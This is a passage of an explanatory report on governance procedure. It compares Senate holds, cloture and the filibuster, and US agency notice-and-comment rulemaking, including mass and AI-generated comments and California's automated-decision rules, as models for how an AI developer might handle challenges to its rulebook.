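The Senate would get little done if it followed these steps for everything, so it does most routine business by unanimous consent. The party leaders ask every senator's office whether anyone objects to passing a bill or approving a group of the president's nominees. A senator who says they would object has placed a hold. The leaders can ignore a hold, but then they must spend floor time on cloture.

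A senator can place a hold for reasons unrelated to the nominee. For most of 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up military promotions, more than 400 by the end, to protest against a Pentagon policy of paying for troops' travel to obtain abortions. He had no objection to most of the officers. The majority could have overridden him on each promotion, but it was unwilling to spend the hours that would have taken.

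Under the rules in force since 2019, each contested nominee for a mid-level executive post needs a cloture vote, up to two hours of further consideration and a confirmation vote. A roll call takes at least 15 minutes, so each nominee can use up two and a half hours of floor time. If the minority contests 48 nominees, they can use up 120 hours. Confirming Tuberville's 400 officers this way would have taken about 1,000 hours.

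| Procedure for 48 nominees | Roll calls | Maximum floor time | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | 0 | A few minutes | Less than one |
| One by one, 30 hours each (before April 2019) | 96 | 1,464 hours | 183 |
| One by one, 2 hours each | 96 | 120 hours | 15 |
| As one batch (since September 2025) | 4 | 61 hours | 8 |

The last row uses the procedure in the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025). The Senate first debates a resolution that lists the nominees, then the nominees together, with up to 30 hours for each stage. A batch saves floor time once it contains about 25 names. The table leaves out the waiting days because the Senate can do other work during them.

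### How obstruction became cheap

Obstructors once had to hold the floor in person. In 1957 Strom Thurmond spoke for more than 24 hours against a civil rights bill, which passed soon afterwards. In 1964 southern senators took turns for about 60 working days against the Civil Rights Act, until 71 senators voted for cloture. Holding the floor exhausted the obstructors, and it angered their colleagues because the Senate could do almost nothing else in the meantime.

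Obstruction also burdened the majority, often more than the obstructors. The obstructors needed only one senator on the floor at a time, while their opponents had to keep a majority of the whole Senate nearby. An obstructor could ask for a count at three in the morning, and the Senate has to stop if fewer than 51 members appear. Over a 12-hour night, the obstructors spend 12 senator-hours and their opponents more than 600.

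In the early 1970s the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, introduced a two-track system, in which the Senate sets a filibustered bill aside for part of the day and works on other business. This solved the problem that ruined many sessions of the Polish parliament, where one deputy's objection also destroyed laws that nobody opposed. But obstructors no longer had to keep talking, and they no longer angered other senators by delaying bills those senators cared about. Mesa (2026) writes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that a senator today "can simply object".

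The political scientist Gregory Koger, in *Filibustering* (2010), counted obstruction in both chambers of Congress from its early years, using delaying motions, missing quorums and press reports. He gives the two-track system less of the blame, arguing that a growing workload and easier travel had made senators' time too valuable to spend waiting out a filibuster, and that leaders had already begun turning to cloture in the 1960s. If he is right, the second track was mainly a way to cope with obstruction that the majority had stopped trying to outlast.

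In 1975 the Senate also moved some of the burden onto the majority by changing the threshold for cloture from two thirds of the senators voting to three fifths of its full membership, or 60 votes. When fewer than 90 senators vote, two thirds of them is fewer than 60, so the new threshold can be harder to meet. Under the old rule, obstructors who stayed away reduced the number of votes the majority needed. Now the majority needs 60 votes even if they are absent.

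Reformers have tried to put the burden back on objectors. A 2013 resolution, defended that January in the Congressional Record (2013), would have made them explain themselves on the floor. Senator Jeff Merkley's resolution (U.S. Senate, 2018) would have let cloture succeed unless more than two fifths of all senators, normally 41, voted against it. On 20 March 2026 a cloture vote on funding the Department of Homeland Security failed by 47 to 37. Under Merkley's rule the same votes would have ended the debate, although opponents would presumably have brought in the four more senators they needed to block it.

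For a challenge gate, the amount of work an obstructor must do matters less than how it compares with the developer's. A developer could require the video company from the ibuprofen example to attend a weekly hearing to keep its challenge open. But if the company sends one lawyer and the developer has to send its whole drafting team, the hearing helps the company. Requiring challengers to renew in writing would be much less work for the developer, though it would also burden the kidney patients, who have no lawyer.

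### Counting cloture motions

The table gives selected Congresses from the U.S. Senate's *Senate Action on Cloture Motions*.

| Congress | Motions filed | Cloture votes | Votes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 23 | 13 | 3 |
| 1983–84 | 41 | 19 | 11 |
| 1987–88 | 54 | 43 | 12 |
| 1995–96 | 82 | 50 | 9 |
| 2001–02 | 71 | 61 | 34 |
| 2007–08 | 139 | 112 | 61 |
| 2011–12 | 115 | 73 | 41 |

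The use of cloture has continued to rise. Senators filed 253 cloture motions from January 2025 to 20 May 2026, less than a full Congress, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*. Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn't Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation* reports that cloture succeeded only five times between 1917 and 1962.

These figures count attempts to end debate, not filibusters, and such attempts can occur without open opposition. On 13 May 2026, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 0 for cloture on taking up a proposal to withhold senators' pay during government shutdowns. Leaders now often file a motion as soon as a bill comes up, to keep to a timetable. Of the 39 motions filed in 2026 up to 20 May, 23 concerned nominees, for whom a simple majority can end debate, and all 23 succeeded. Of the 16 on other business, nine failed.

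Repetition also inflates the count. The Homeland Security bill alone accounts for four of those nine failures, and those four motions produced seven failed votes because the Senate voted again on three of them. Counting conventions also vary. Brookings' *Attempted and Successful Cloture Votes, 66th* (2017) counts a single vote on five nominees in 1993 as five attempts, while the Senate's current list counts a batch of dozens of nominees as one motion.

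The larger error is that the table undercounts filibusters. A leader who expects a filibuster may never bring the bill to the floor, or may weaken it beforehand, and neither choice appears in the table. The Congressional Research Service (2013) notes that there is no way to identify these threatened filibusters.

### What political scientists disagree about

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) has the clearest theory of what a 60-vote threshold does. Suppose each of the 100 senators wants to spend a different whole number of units on a programme, from 1 to 100, and votes for whichever option is closer to that number. Spending is now 45. A majority would like a little more, but any increase needs the vote of the senator who wants 41, and that senator prefers 45 to anything higher, so the increase fails. By the same reasoning, no level between 41 and 60 can change in either direction.

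If spending is now 20, however, the senator who wants 41 will accept any new level up to 62, so the majority can set the level it wants. The threshold therefore blocks small corrections to a policy near the middle but allows changes to one that nearly everyone dislikes. Likewise, a supermajority gate for AI rules would probably not have blocked changes to a rule forbidding a model to discuss medicines at all, but it could block changes to a dose rule that was only slightly too cautious.

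Krehbiel's full model adds the president's veto, which Congress can override only with two thirds of each chamber. It predicts frequent deadlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and large, bipartisan majorities for the laws that do pass. Krehbiel's tests, which used major laws since the Second World War and data on which members switched sides in cloture and veto votes, supported both predictions. Votes in 2026 look similar. On 30 September, 57 senators voted to take up a bill on who pays for upgrading the electricity grid for very large customers, and 53 voted to take up one restricting share ownership by members of Congress, but both motions failed.

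The threshold is fixed in the model, and historians of the Senate disagree about why it survives. In *Politics or Principle?* (1997), Sarah Binder and Steven Smith compared senators' professed belief in free debate with the record of filibusters and votes on reform. They found that senators' positions on reform mostly followed their policy interests, and that filibusters had defeated bills with majority support, many of them on civil rights. They argue that the rule persists largely because the senators who benefit from it can also filibuster attempts to change it.

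Gregory Wawro and Eric Schickler reach a different view in *Filibuster* (2006). They studied the size of the coalitions that passed laws, especially before 1917, when the Senate had no cloture rule. Narrow majorities regularly passed important laws. If any determined minority could have blocked a bill, only near-unanimous bills would have passed. Obstruction worked best in the last weeks of a Congress, when time was short. Wawro and Schickler think minorities held back partly because a majority that lost patience could have changed the rules. On this view, the filibuster survives because enough members of each majority want to keep it.

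Koger's explanation puts more weight on the burden of waiting. So does *The Filibuster as a War of Attrition* (2016), in which Douglas Dion and colleagues model the old talking filibuster as a contest of endurance, with each side unsure how long the other can last. The model fits the Senate of 1964 better than that of 2026, when an obstructor can hold out from home with almost no effort and so has little reason to give way.

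*Limited Obstruction* (2018), by Christian Fong and Krehbiel, examines a weaker power, the right to delay a decision but not prevent it. Because a majority's time is limited, a minority that can delay contested items gives the majority a reason to take up less contested ones first. Fong and Krehbiel tested this on nominations before and after a 2013 change that removed the minority's veto over most nominees but left it able to delay them, and the evidence fitted their model.

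Before 2013 the Senate confirmed the vast majority of nominees without a roll call. The share fell to 37% in 2023–24 and to zero in the first nine months of 2025. The minority could no longer block nominees, so it withheld its consent to skip the roll call, which took up hours of the majority's time. A developer that replaces a veto with a fixed maximum delay should expect challengers to use all of the delay, and should plan for them to do so on every rule at once.

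### Ways past the 60 votes

Congress has exempted certain tax and spending bills from the supermajority requirement through a procedure called budget reconciliation, which limits Senate debate so that a simple majority can pass them. Strict limits on what these bills may contain distort the resulting laws. For example, Congress made most of the personal tax cuts of 2017 expire after eight years to comply with a ban on increasing deficits beyond the budget period. An exemption for one type of AI rule would similarly tempt drafters to write other rules in that form.

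The majority can also reinterpret the cloture rule, a step so provocative that senators call it the nuclear option. Ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules takes two thirds of those voting, but a simple majority can reverse the presiding officer's reading of the existing rules, which has much the same effect as changing them. Republicans did this on 11 September 2025, after a motion to end debate on a list of 48 nominees failed with 52 votes in favour.

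1. The majority leader, John Thune, moved to reconsider the failed vote. This put the Senate in a position where nobody could debate what came next.
2. He asserted that a simple majority was enough for cloture on such a list.
3. The presiding officer ruled, correctly, that it was not.
4. Thune appealed, and the Senate overturned the ruling by 53 to 45.
5. The Senate repeated the original vote, and 53 votes now sufficed.

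A second round of votes the following week extended the precedent from the list to the nominees themselves. All 48 took office after a vote on 18 September, and on 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed 74 nominations in one vote. It still confirms judges and the highest executive officials one at a time. Democrats had begun this series of changes in 2013 by lowering the threshold for closing debate to a majority for all nominees except those to the Supreme Court, and Republicans included the Supreme Court in 2017. Republicans justified the 2025 change by saying that Democrats had refused consent to every nominee. In the Congressional Record (2025), one senator argues that this refusal was itself the nuclear option.

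Wawro and Schickler's idea that the threat restrains obstruction can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose obstruction costs a party D a year while it is in the majority, and losing its own power to obstruct would cost it M a year while it is in the minority. If it expects to spend a share q of future years in the minority, abolition pays when

(1 − q)D > qM.

A party that expects to alternate evenly with its rival will tolerate obstruction until D exceeds M. A party that expects to be in the minority only one year in five will act once D passes a quarter of M. A prudent minority therefore limits its obstruction to keep D below that point. In 2005, when Republicans threatened to end filibusters against judges, seven senators from each party agreed to let several disputed nominees through and reserve the filibuster for "extraordinary circumstances". The threat worked less well in 2013. Roll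 Call's *Senate Filibuster Rules Changes at a Glance* (2013) describes modest changes made that January, including a faster cloture vote when both leaders and seven senators from each side sign the motion. The majority still carried out its threat in November.

Changing the filibuster depends on the 51st senator, who is often more cautious than the party's leaders. In January 2022 a Democratic attempt to require talking filibusters on voting rights failed because two of the party's 50 senators refused to support it. In 2026 President Trump pressed Republicans to abolish the filibuster to pass an elections bill, and Thune repeatedly answered that he lacked the votes.

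The 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills still stands in December 2026. Democrats will hold 56 seats from 3 January 2027, and because the Republican vice-president breaks ties, they need 51 of their own votes to change the rule. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts at least four members of the caucus who oppose abolition. Chuck Schumer, re-elected as the party's leader on 1 December, has not committed himself. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, so abolition would gain Democrats little before then, and their D in the inequality is small for now.

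Merkley and a Republican, Steve Daines, have proposed a milder reform, which needs 67 votes. It would keep a cloture vote before final passage but abolish cloture votes on nominations, amendments and motions to take up a bill (Krakoff, 2026, *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to "Save the Senate"*). Bipartisan bills that had cleared committee could pass by a simple majority on a fast track. Legislative Procedure objects in an analysis that this would shift power from the full Senate to a subset of its members.

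The threat of abolition would work differently at an AI company. The Senate's kind of restraint depends on a majority that might one day want the veto for itself. A developer that imposes a gate on its own rules never expects to file challenges, so its q is close to zero and it gains from abolishing the gate as soon as obstruction becomes a nuisance. Challengers who know this will hold back, including those with serious challenges.

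### Does the filibuster moderate, and whom does it protect?

Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that defenders of the threshold argue it encourages debate and gives the minority party some power. One case that fits is a bill to regulate stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. The bill failed its first cloture vote in May 2025. Its sponsors negotiated changes, and 11 days later 66 senators voted to take it up. The challenge closed because the text had changed, which is how a gate should work.

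The government shutdown that autumn fits less well. Democrats withheld their votes from a temporary funding bill because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies. Cloture failed 12 times between 1 October and 4 November, while many federal employees went without pay, then succeeded on 9 November with exactly 60 votes. The Democrats who settled had won a promise of a vote on the subsidies. In that vote, in December, 51 senators supported the measure, but it needed 60. Both sides had used the 60-vote requirement to block a bill, and neither got what it wanted on health care.

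The evidence on moderation is hard to weigh because outside observers can't easily distinguish a compromise from a weakened bill. Senators sometimes accept changes only to avoid a filibuster, and whether this improves a law depends on the merit of the objections. Krehbiel's model suggests that a 60-vote threshold has a limited benefit. The threshold protects policies near the centre from a narrow majority, which makes law more stable when power changes hands, but it protects them equally whether they are slightly good or slightly bad.

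The filibuster has a poor record of protecting minorities. It gives a veto to a minority of senators, and for decades southern senators used it against bills to stop lynching and to secure Black Americans' right to vote. Black southerners, most of whom could not vote, had nobody in the Senate to filibuster on their behalf. A minority of senators also does not represent any fixed share of the public. Because each state has two senators, 41 senators could in principle come from states with about 11% of the population, although senators from those states rarely vote together.

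The filibuster has also protected people whom a narrow majority would have harmed, and each party can name bills from the other that it is glad were blocked. But it protects people only when 41 senators take up their cause. Similarly, a rule that let two fifths of a review board block a draft would do little for the kidney patients in the ibuprofen example unless someone on the board spoke for them. Letting the patients file their own challenge, and requiring the developer to answer it, might protect them better.

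## US agency rulemaking: comments must be answered, not satisfied

Anyone can object to a regulation that a US federal agency proposes, and the agency must reply to every serious objection before it adopts the regulation. The challenger does not have to accept the reply, so nobody outside the government can veto the regulation. Agencies use this procedure, known as notice and comment, to set fuel economy standards, decide which species count as endangered and define what farmers may sell as organic.

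### From proposal to final rule

Congress created notice and comment in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) describes the main steps.

1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the law that gives it authority to act.
2. Anyone interested can send comments, usually for at least 30 days.
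3. The agency reviews the comments and responds to the "significant" ones. It may change the proposal as a result.
4. The agency publishes the final rule, together with a statement of its basis and purpose.

People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside.

A comment that objects to the proposal is a challenge, and the word "significant" serves as a validity test. In a 1977 case between the television company Home Box Office and its regulator, a federal appeals court explained that an agency need only answer comments that raise a relevant point and would, if true, require a change to the rule. In the ibuprofen example, the pharmacist's challenge would pass this test and the video company's would probably fail.

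A US agency can close a challenge by replying to it, whether it accepts the point or explains why it does not. Under a zero-open-challenge gate, somebody has to satisfy the challenger or overrule it. Under the agency's procedure, the drafting team could tell the video company why it disagreed and adopt the ibuprofen rule the same day.

### A court can reopen the challenge

The risk of a lawsuit discourages agencies from dismissing every challenge in a sentence. In 1981 the federal road safety agency scrapped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that manufacturers would mostly install belts that owners could detach. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The court sent the matter back for a better explanation, without deciding whether airbags were a good idea, and the government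 adopted a new requirement the following year.

A court can also suspend a rule over a poor reply while it is still deciding the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to reduce pollution that drifts across state borders. Commenters had said that some states might drop out of the plan, and five justices thought the EPA had probably failed to explain why it would still make sense if they did. The other four doubted that anyone had clearly made this challenge during the comment period. Agencies must therefore guess which sentences in thousands of pages of comments a court will later treat as a challenge.

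This threat does not help all challengers equally. Suppose that accepting a challenge would cost the agency C, that a careful reply would cost it R, and that losing in court would cost it L. If q is the chance that the challenge leads to such a loss despite the reply, accepting the challenge is cheaper when

C < R + qL.

With C at 10 units, R at 1 and L at 100, the agency should give way once q exceeds 9%. A company with good lawyers may well pose that much risk, but a patients' group that cannot afford to sue poses almost none, even if its challenge is just as good. Courts reduce the difference a little by usually letting a litigant rely on a point that someone else raised in the comments, but the patients would still need a litigant who cared about their point.

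No court reviews an AI developer's replies to challenges about its own rulebook, so a developer that copied notice and comment without adding an outside referee would be copying only the easier half. If appeals were free, the kidney patients could use them as readily as the video company, but the company would presumably appeal every time.

### The fast track that one comment can stop

Agencies also have a procedure close to a zero-open-challenge gate. When an agency expects no opposition, it can publish a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone files a significant adverse comment. *Federal Rulemaking*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), cites as one example a Department of Energy rule that the department confirmed after receiving no adverse comments.

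If an adverse comment arrives, the agency withdraws the rule and can propose it again through ordinary notice and comment. A lone challenger can therefore delay the rule but not block it, because the ordinary procedure gives challengers no veto. This arrangement seems sensible for small changes to an AI rulebook. The developer could adopt a change after two weeks if nobody challenged it, and otherwise answer the challenges in writing and have a referee check the answers. The video company could still delay a change by filing a challenge, but only for as long as the ordinary procedure takes.

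### Has the duty to answer made rules too slow?

Many legal scholars think notice and comment has become so burdensome that agencies struggle to write rules. The best-known version of this argument is law professor Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). Congress had intended a quick procedure with a short explanation at the end. Then judges began demanding detailed replies and evidence, presidents added White House reviews, and Congress required further analyses. An agency cannot know which reply a court will find inadequate, so it has to prepare every reply as if it will be challenged in court.

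McGarity expected agencies to respond by writing fewer rules, abandoning more proposals and taking longer over the rest. According to the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification*, the argument was also that agencies were turning to other ways of setting policy. They could, for instance, issue informal guidance, on which the public has no right to comment. If this is right, a demanding duty to answer challenges can leave the public with less say than a lighter one.

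Agencies can sometimes skip the proposal stage too. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them. Some of these rules dealt with emergencies or covered matters where the agency had no discretion, so the figure does not measure evasion.

Large rulemakings look slow. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules from four agencies that regulate transport, the environment, food and drugs, and financial markets. The rules took about four years on average from start to finish, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all rules or all agencies.

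The 2009 review is also weak evidence that comments cause the delay. Agencies had little data on how they spent the time. The two laws that officials said required the most work cover government paperwork and the effects of rules on small organisations, not the duty to answer comments.

### The test on Interior Department rules

A fair test needs many rules, from before and after the supposed slowdown. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) traced every notice-and-comment rule proposed between 1950 and 1990 by the Department of the Interior, whose responsibilities include national parks, grazing land, mining and endangered species. They matched 2,718 final rules to their proposals and compared those proposed up to 1975 with those proposed later, when the courts and the White House were supposed to have slowed rulemaking.

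| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Almost 89% | Almost 88% |
| Successful proposals finished within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Successful proposals finished within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time to finish 90% of successful proposals | About one year | About two years |

Excluding the early 1950s, when it rarely used the procedure, the department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. The share of proposals that succeeded barely changed. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed and fairly weak.

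The study's figures on speed support the critics more than this conclusion suggests. The share of successful proposals that took more than a year rose from about 10% to about 35%. Whether that is serious depends on what the public lost while it waited, which the study did not measure. The steady success rate may also be misleading, as the researchers acknowledge, because an agency that expects trouble may never publish a proposal. The Senate's count of cloture motions likewise leaves out measures that were never brought forward because trouble was expected.

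Other statistical studies found less slowing. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect might fade or reverse for proposals pending a long time. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

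### What the averages leave out

Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long accepted McGarity's argument, raised several objections to the Interior study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He pointed out that the researchers measured time only from the publication of the agency's proposal, when most of the work may already be over. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters had studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule.

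Agencies spend a long time preparing proposals partly because courts can strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. An agency therefore needs a nearly finished text before it asks for comments. The procedure is supposed to improve drafts, but the public gets to comment when the agency has the most to lose by changing its mind.

Pierce also objected that the study mixed major rules with minor ones. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, mostly uncontroversial, and only about a hundred have large economic effects. Pierce expects delays in those hundred. The Interior data offer some support for this. From 1974 to 1990, the department's wildlife agency finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. Endangered species rules are often more controversial or depend on harder science.

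Pierce's remaining objection is to the dates. He argues that judges had already slowed rulemaking before 1975, and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 made it somewhat easier again, so comparing the two periods could not reveal the problem. He would rather compare modern agencies with those of the nineteenth century. In 1852 Congress set up a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, and according to Pierce it took the necessary measures within five years.

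Pierce goes too far when he applies the EPA's ratio of preparation time to the Interior rules and infers that most of them really took six to eight years. Rules on toxic air pollution are among the most technical that any agency writes, and a routine change to hunting regulations is unlikely to have needed similar preparation. Pierce also concedes that nobody had studied a large enough sample of major rules to give reliable averages.

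The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Notice and comment appears to work well for routine rules, but slowly for a small number of contested, expensive ones. It is unclear how much of that delay comes from the duty to answer comments. If an AI developer had to reply in writing to every valid challenge, it could reasonably expect little added delay for a change in how a model discusses ibuprofen, and much more for a rule that an entire industry wanted to stop.

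Even the quicker rules may be slow for AI. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for regulating AI because the technology moves faster than agencies do. A wait of 200 days is already too long for a developer that writes its behavioural rules up to three months ahead, as OpenAI usually does.

### Who comments, and whose comments change the rule

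Anyone can comment for free, but writing a comment that an agency must take seriously requires time and expertise. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. Business commenters had more influence on a rule when they made up a larger share of its commenters.

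This pattern could arise from regulatory capture or from better comments. A manufacturer knows more about its machines than a regulator does, and some of the changes it requests will correct mistakes. The study measured whether rules moved towards a group's wishes, not whether they improved. Even if every business comment was accurate, a rule that receives corrections mainly from one side will tend to drift towards that side.

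The imbalance between industry and public interest groups can be larger before a proposal appears than in the comments on it. In the 90 EPA rulemakings that Pierce cites, industry sent about four fifths of the comments. Before the proposals appeared, it had well over a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.

Similar evidence comes from rulemaking under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required financial regulators to write hundreds of rules after the banking crisis. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), Kimberly Krawiec used the regulators' published logs of meetings with outsiders to study the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. In the 15 months before regulators formally proposed the rule, banks, their trade associations and their law firms took part in about 93% of the meetings, while public interest groups,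 unions, researchers and everyone else accounted for about 7%. Ordinary citizens had sent thousands of comments on an earlier official study of the rule, but most were copies of a form letter with little for a regulator to answer.

Meetings are evidence of access rather than influence, and the banks ended up with a rule that many of them had opposed. Still, judging by the logs, a fair comment period can come too late to correct an unfair start. If the video company helps an AI developer write the first draft on medicines, the patients' group will spend the comment period arguing against text that the video company already likes. Publishing a log of contacts before the draft would not remove this advantage, but challengers could at least see where a sentence came from.

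### Millions of comments

Agencies must answer arguments rather than count comments, so a million copies of one comment require only one reply. In principle this makes notice and comment resistant to flooding, but people flood it anyway, partly because large numbers look like public support.

In the most extreme case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced over 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, mostly through marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters but instead used people's names without permission. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software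 to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names. The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

At one minute per comment, one full-time employee would need more than 180 years to read all 22 million. The FCC said it relied on the substance of comments rather than their number, and it repealed the rules in December 2017.

A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but sent three questions back to the FCC, including how the repeal would affect public safety. Local officials and emergency services had raised this in their comments, and the court found that the FCC had not dealt with it properly. A handful of genuine comments thus forced the agency to reconsider part of its decision, which the 18 million fake ones had not done. The FCC gave a fuller answer in 2020 but kept the repeal.

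### When every fake comment is different

Investigators could find the student's comments because they were repetitive, but language models can write comments without that repetition. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the change. When Weiss asked people to tell the generated comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the government about the generated comments so that it could disregard them.

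Southern California's regional air quality agency proposed rules to shift households gradually from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy software. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the rules in June 2025 by seven votes to five.

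Three denials in a small sample cannot show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and nobody can say whether the comments decided the vote. Some senders no doubt meant what they sent, and gas and property interests also opposed the rules by other means. But most of the board's members are local politicians, who have reason to care how many voters seem angry. A duty to answer arguments offers little protection when the people who adopt the rule are swayed by the number of comments.

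In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It advised agencies to consider software that detects duplicates, to publish one example of a repeated comment instead of every copy, and to let people ask for the removal of comments sent in their names. The Conference treats a false name mainly as a wrong to the person whose name was used. A machine-written argument may still be correct, and if it is, the agency should address it.

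The same year, a council of federal data officers tested software that groups similar comments by topic so that staff can read one cluster at a time. Such tools work best on copied comments and help less if a company asks a model for 10,000 different technical challenges, each with its own plausible evidence. At two hours per reply, ten people would need a year to answer them. Newer models could also draft the replies, but someone must check that the model has not invented an answer or merged a real challenge with a false one. These shortcuts are risky because the software may overlook a challenge that a court considers important.

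Flooding an AI developer with challenges would be more dangerous if the developer could adopt a rule only when no challenge was open, as in a simulated AI constitution that was flooded with false challenges. If the developer only had to answer challenges, the flood would take up staff time, but it could still adopt the rule once it had replied to the valid ones.

### California's rules on automated decisions

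The California Privacy Protection Agency recently put AI rules through the state's version of notice and comment. The rules cover automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal information to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The agency wrote them together with rules on cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

State law is stricter than federal law in some ways. The California Privacy Protection Agency committed to answering every comment it received, as it explained at a hearing recorded in its *Public Comment Session* (2025). It also had to invite new comments on any substantial change, and a separate state office then reviewed the finished rules.

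| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | The board votes 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking |
| 22 November 2024 to 19 February 2025 | First comment period, which the agency extends because of the Los Angeles wildfires |
| 4 April 2025 | The board discusses the comments and asks for a narrower text |
| 9 May to 2 June 2025 | Second comment period, on the changes |
| 24 July 2025 | The board adopts the rules 5–0 |
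| 23 September 2025 | The state's Office of Administrative Law approves them |
| 1 January 2026 | The rules take effect |
| 1 January 2027 | Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions |

The formal stage took eight months from notice to adoption, but drafting began long before that. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) dates the agency's first proposals to early 2023.

The California Privacy Protection Agency received 630 submissions, totalling 1,664 pages, in the first comment period. Staff said at the April meeting that about 430 came from a letter-writing campaign by consumers who supported the draft, about 165 from industry groups and similar organisations, and 13 from civil society organisations (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Although a simple count would have favoured the draft by a wide margin, the agency narrowed it substantially.

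### What the agency gave up

The most important change narrowed the definition. The draft covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) attributes this change to comments asking for closer agreement with other jurisdictions. The agency also wanted to make the rules simpler to implement.

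The agency also narrowed the rest of the text. It removed decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the "significant decisions" that trigger the duties. It excluded advertising, dropped a separate notice for people who receive an adverse decision, and deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the rules no longer used the term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency's estimate of the whole package's ten-year cost to businesses fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

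Consumer groups thought the new definition would be easy to evade. CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, had already warned about the wider draft, citing a New York City law under which employers in effect decide whether their own hiring software is covered. After the change, Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* objected that companies could appoint a human reviewer in name only.

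The final text partly addresses that challenge. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it would not meet this standard. But outsiders would struggle to prove how carefully a manager had read each recommendation, so the consumer groups' worry about enforcement remains reasonable.

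### Persuasion or the threat of a lawsuit?

Many industry comments contained legal arguments as well as practical ones. At the April meeting Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who had voted against starting the process, said the comments gave opponents "the very explicit blueprints" for challenging the rules in court. Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) lists six possible grounds that Mactaggart wanted staff to examine, including free speech and the limits of the agency's powers. The Daily Journal's *California Privacy Board warned of lawsuits over ADMT rules* (2025) reports a board member's account that industry had told the agency it would be sued.

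The board also had a November 2025 deadline. If it missed that date, substantially changed rules would need a new notice, a new economic assessment and another 45-day comment period, so opponents could gain a lot by delaying the board. In the inequality above, the expected loss from a fight was high, and the 430 supportive letters did nothing to reduce it. The agency's stated reasons do not mention lawsuits, and matching other states' laws does benefit businesses that operate in several of them. The timing of the concessions suggests that persuasion and legal risk both played a part, but we cannot tell from the public record how much each contributed.

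The California Privacy Protection Agency received 575 pages of comments from 70 organisations and individuals in the second comment period, and made no further substantive changes. It answered the comments in a 141-page table. *FSOR Appendix B* records, for example, a challenge that the key definitions were too broad and had no meaningful connection to privacy. The agency closed the challenge by replying that it disagreed, and that the definitions were within its authority and served the purposes of the privacy law.

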